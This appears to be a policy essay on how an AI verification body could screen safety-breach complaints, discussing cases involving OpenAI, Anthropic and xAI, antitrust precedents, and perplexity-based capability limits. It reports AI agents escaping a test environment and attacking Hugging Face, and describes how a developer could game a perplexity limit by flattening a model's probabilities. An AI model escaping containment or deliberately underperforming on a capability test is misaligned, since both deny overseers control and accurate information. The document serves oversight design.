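In the sixth step, how far the body should go depends on what a check costs and how likely a breach is. Suppose discovering a real breach is worth $5 million to the public, a request for records costs $100,000 across everyone involved, and a full inspection costs $2 million. If a careless rival's accusation raises the chance of a breach to only 17%, as in the earlier Bayesian example, checking is worth 0.17 × $5 million, or $850,000. That justifies requesting records but not an inspection. If the records raise the chance to 67%, an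 inspection is worth $3.35 million and the body should go ahead. These figures can't be estimated precisely, but even rough estimates would prevent a rival from getting an inspection just by asking.

The last step is deliberately lenient to avoid silencing honest accusers. The signed statement makes a lie easier to prove, because the company's emails and financial records can show whether it paid a source and when it learned of the problem. Competitors that are merely careless would go unpunished, but the body could still record how often each company's complaints turn out to be right and review those from unreliable companies last.

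Publishing the complaining competitor's name will discourage some true complaints, since the accused may retaliate. Some competitors will file through someone else and lie about it. The procedure can't prevent this, but it limits the damage, because the examiner in the fifth step has to find support for the claim no matter who made it.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. If this process had been used to screen the watchdog's claim, the first four steps would have been quick, because the group published under its own name and relied on public documents, with no secret source to protect. It would have had to declare that OpenAI had subpoenaed it the previous year, which might suggest a grudge but not a commercial motive.

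The examiner would then have compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report for the model. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that OpenAI describes itself in the report's introduction as "activating associated safeguards" but concedes on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI had replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

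If the body had rejected OpenAI's reading, it would have needed little more than OpenAI's answer on which safeguards were in place. If it had accepted that reading, it would have had to find out how independently the model could work. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's highest score on a benchmark of independent work. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the results of its indirect tests. Without an inspection, the body could have asked for those results and the group's notes and checked that both dated from before the release.

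On the public evidence, OpenAI relied on an interpretation that it stated only when it released the model. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule earlier. That seems right, and a verification body could help by ruling on ambiguous wording before a release. Other companies have needed such a ruling too. Gallagher recounts that a week after xAI set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a 71.9% lying rate, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

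There seems to have been no public ruling on the Midas Project's complaint by early December 2026. In September the group accused OpenAI of at least three more breaches. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new framework that OpenAI published in May to meet California's requirements. OpenAI committed in the framework to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The safety reports for its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the new framework explained how its existing practices met the law.

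Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the reports, but their absence doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned them, just as xAI's missing safety report didn't prove that the company had done no testing. In both cases an examiner could settle the question by asking for the internal assessments and their dates.

### If a rival had filed it

If Anthropic had made the February complaint instead of the Midas Project, the examiner's first comparison would have had the same result, because the words of OpenAI's framework would have meant the same thing. Anthropic would have had to declare that it sells a competing coding tool. It could also have run its own tests of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work unaided, which the Midas Project couldn't do. The body would have needed to repeat those tests with tasks it chose itself, because a rival can pick the tasks most likely to support its case.

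OpenAI would probably have replied by attacking Anthropic's record. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise, to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety standards. Anthropic would therefore have been accusing OpenAI of breaking a kind of promise that Anthropic's own binding framework didn't include. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, but the body should mention this difference in its finding, because otherwise complaints will tend to favour the companies that promise least.

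Timing would also matter more with a rival, which would want the accusation in the news while customers were choosing between the two companies' products, even if the body later rejected it. The body could ask competitors to keep their complaints confidential until the examiner had finished the first comparison. For a dispute about published wording, that might take only a few days.

### Checks that need no accusation

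In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks or developing biological weapons. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic's models also did worse than those two at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards.

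Each company had a reason to look for faults in the other's models, so Anthropic's favourable finding about o3 is especially credible. Since both had agreed to the exercise, neither had to accuse the other or obtain secrets. But the tests covered models that were already on sale, so they couldn't show what either company had done before release. The arrangement also depended on goodwill, which was limited. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while still allowing access for safety testing.

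The victim of a breach can also discover it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

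Hugging Face could report what had happened on its own computers, so it needed no insider at OpenAI and no trade secrets. However, a victim can report only harm that has already happened, and only if it notices. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Mission Local, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then publicised further incidents themselves, which outsiders might otherwise never have heard of.

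California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations in court.

The lawsuit also shows how slowly an official investigation can move. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, a verification body would need the power to punish a developer for withholding records, or the sixth step of the procedure would often fail.

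### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that cooperate on safety can face claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need more than similar public statements, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to bring such a case.

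Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question that autumn opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

A company that reports a rival to a verification body is not agreeing with anyone to do less, so the report itself carries little risk under section 1. The body could create a risk by passing one company's costs or release dates to another, or by organising a boycott of a developer it had found in breach. The procedure avoids the first risk because the complaining company gets nothing back from the body. Governments could avoid the second by letting only officials impose penalties.

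A body that lets competitors judge each other risks being used by one against another and held liable for it. In 1971 a company called Hydrolevel was winning customers from McDonnell & Miller with a new safety device for boilers. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft an apparently neutral question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. An AI verification body will want experts from the industry, but it should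 not let them handle complaints about their competitors.

Companies that file abusive complaints may also have less legal protection if the body is private. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with supporters to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court held that the legal protection for petitioning the government did not cover this, even though many states adopted the association's code as law. A developer that makes a baseless accusation to a private verification body could therefore be easier to sue under antitrust law than one that takes the same accusation to the attorney general.

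### Whether a rival could check a capability limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

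perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. If a model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictions lower the score, so a limit would prohibit models from scoring below a certain number.

Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and if used as the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text.

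A rival could not check such a limit on its own. It would need the probability the model gives to every piece of a chosen text, and developers often don't reveal this even for models on sale. The rival would have no access at all to a model that a company uses only internally. A verification body could run the test inside the developer's own data centre, on text the developer had never seen. It would also have to confirm that it was testing the model the developer actually used, which is one of the problems Baker and colleagues are trying to solve.

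Rivals could still help design the test. Under a limit, a developer near the threshold wants its model to score worse than it could. It could do this by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly, which usually raises perplexity without changing the model's most likely answer. The body could correct for this by adjusting the probabilities before it calculates the score. Competitors would probably think of other tricks, since they train similar models and would gain from catching a cheat. They could explain these tricks to the body without accusing anyone or seeing a rival's model.
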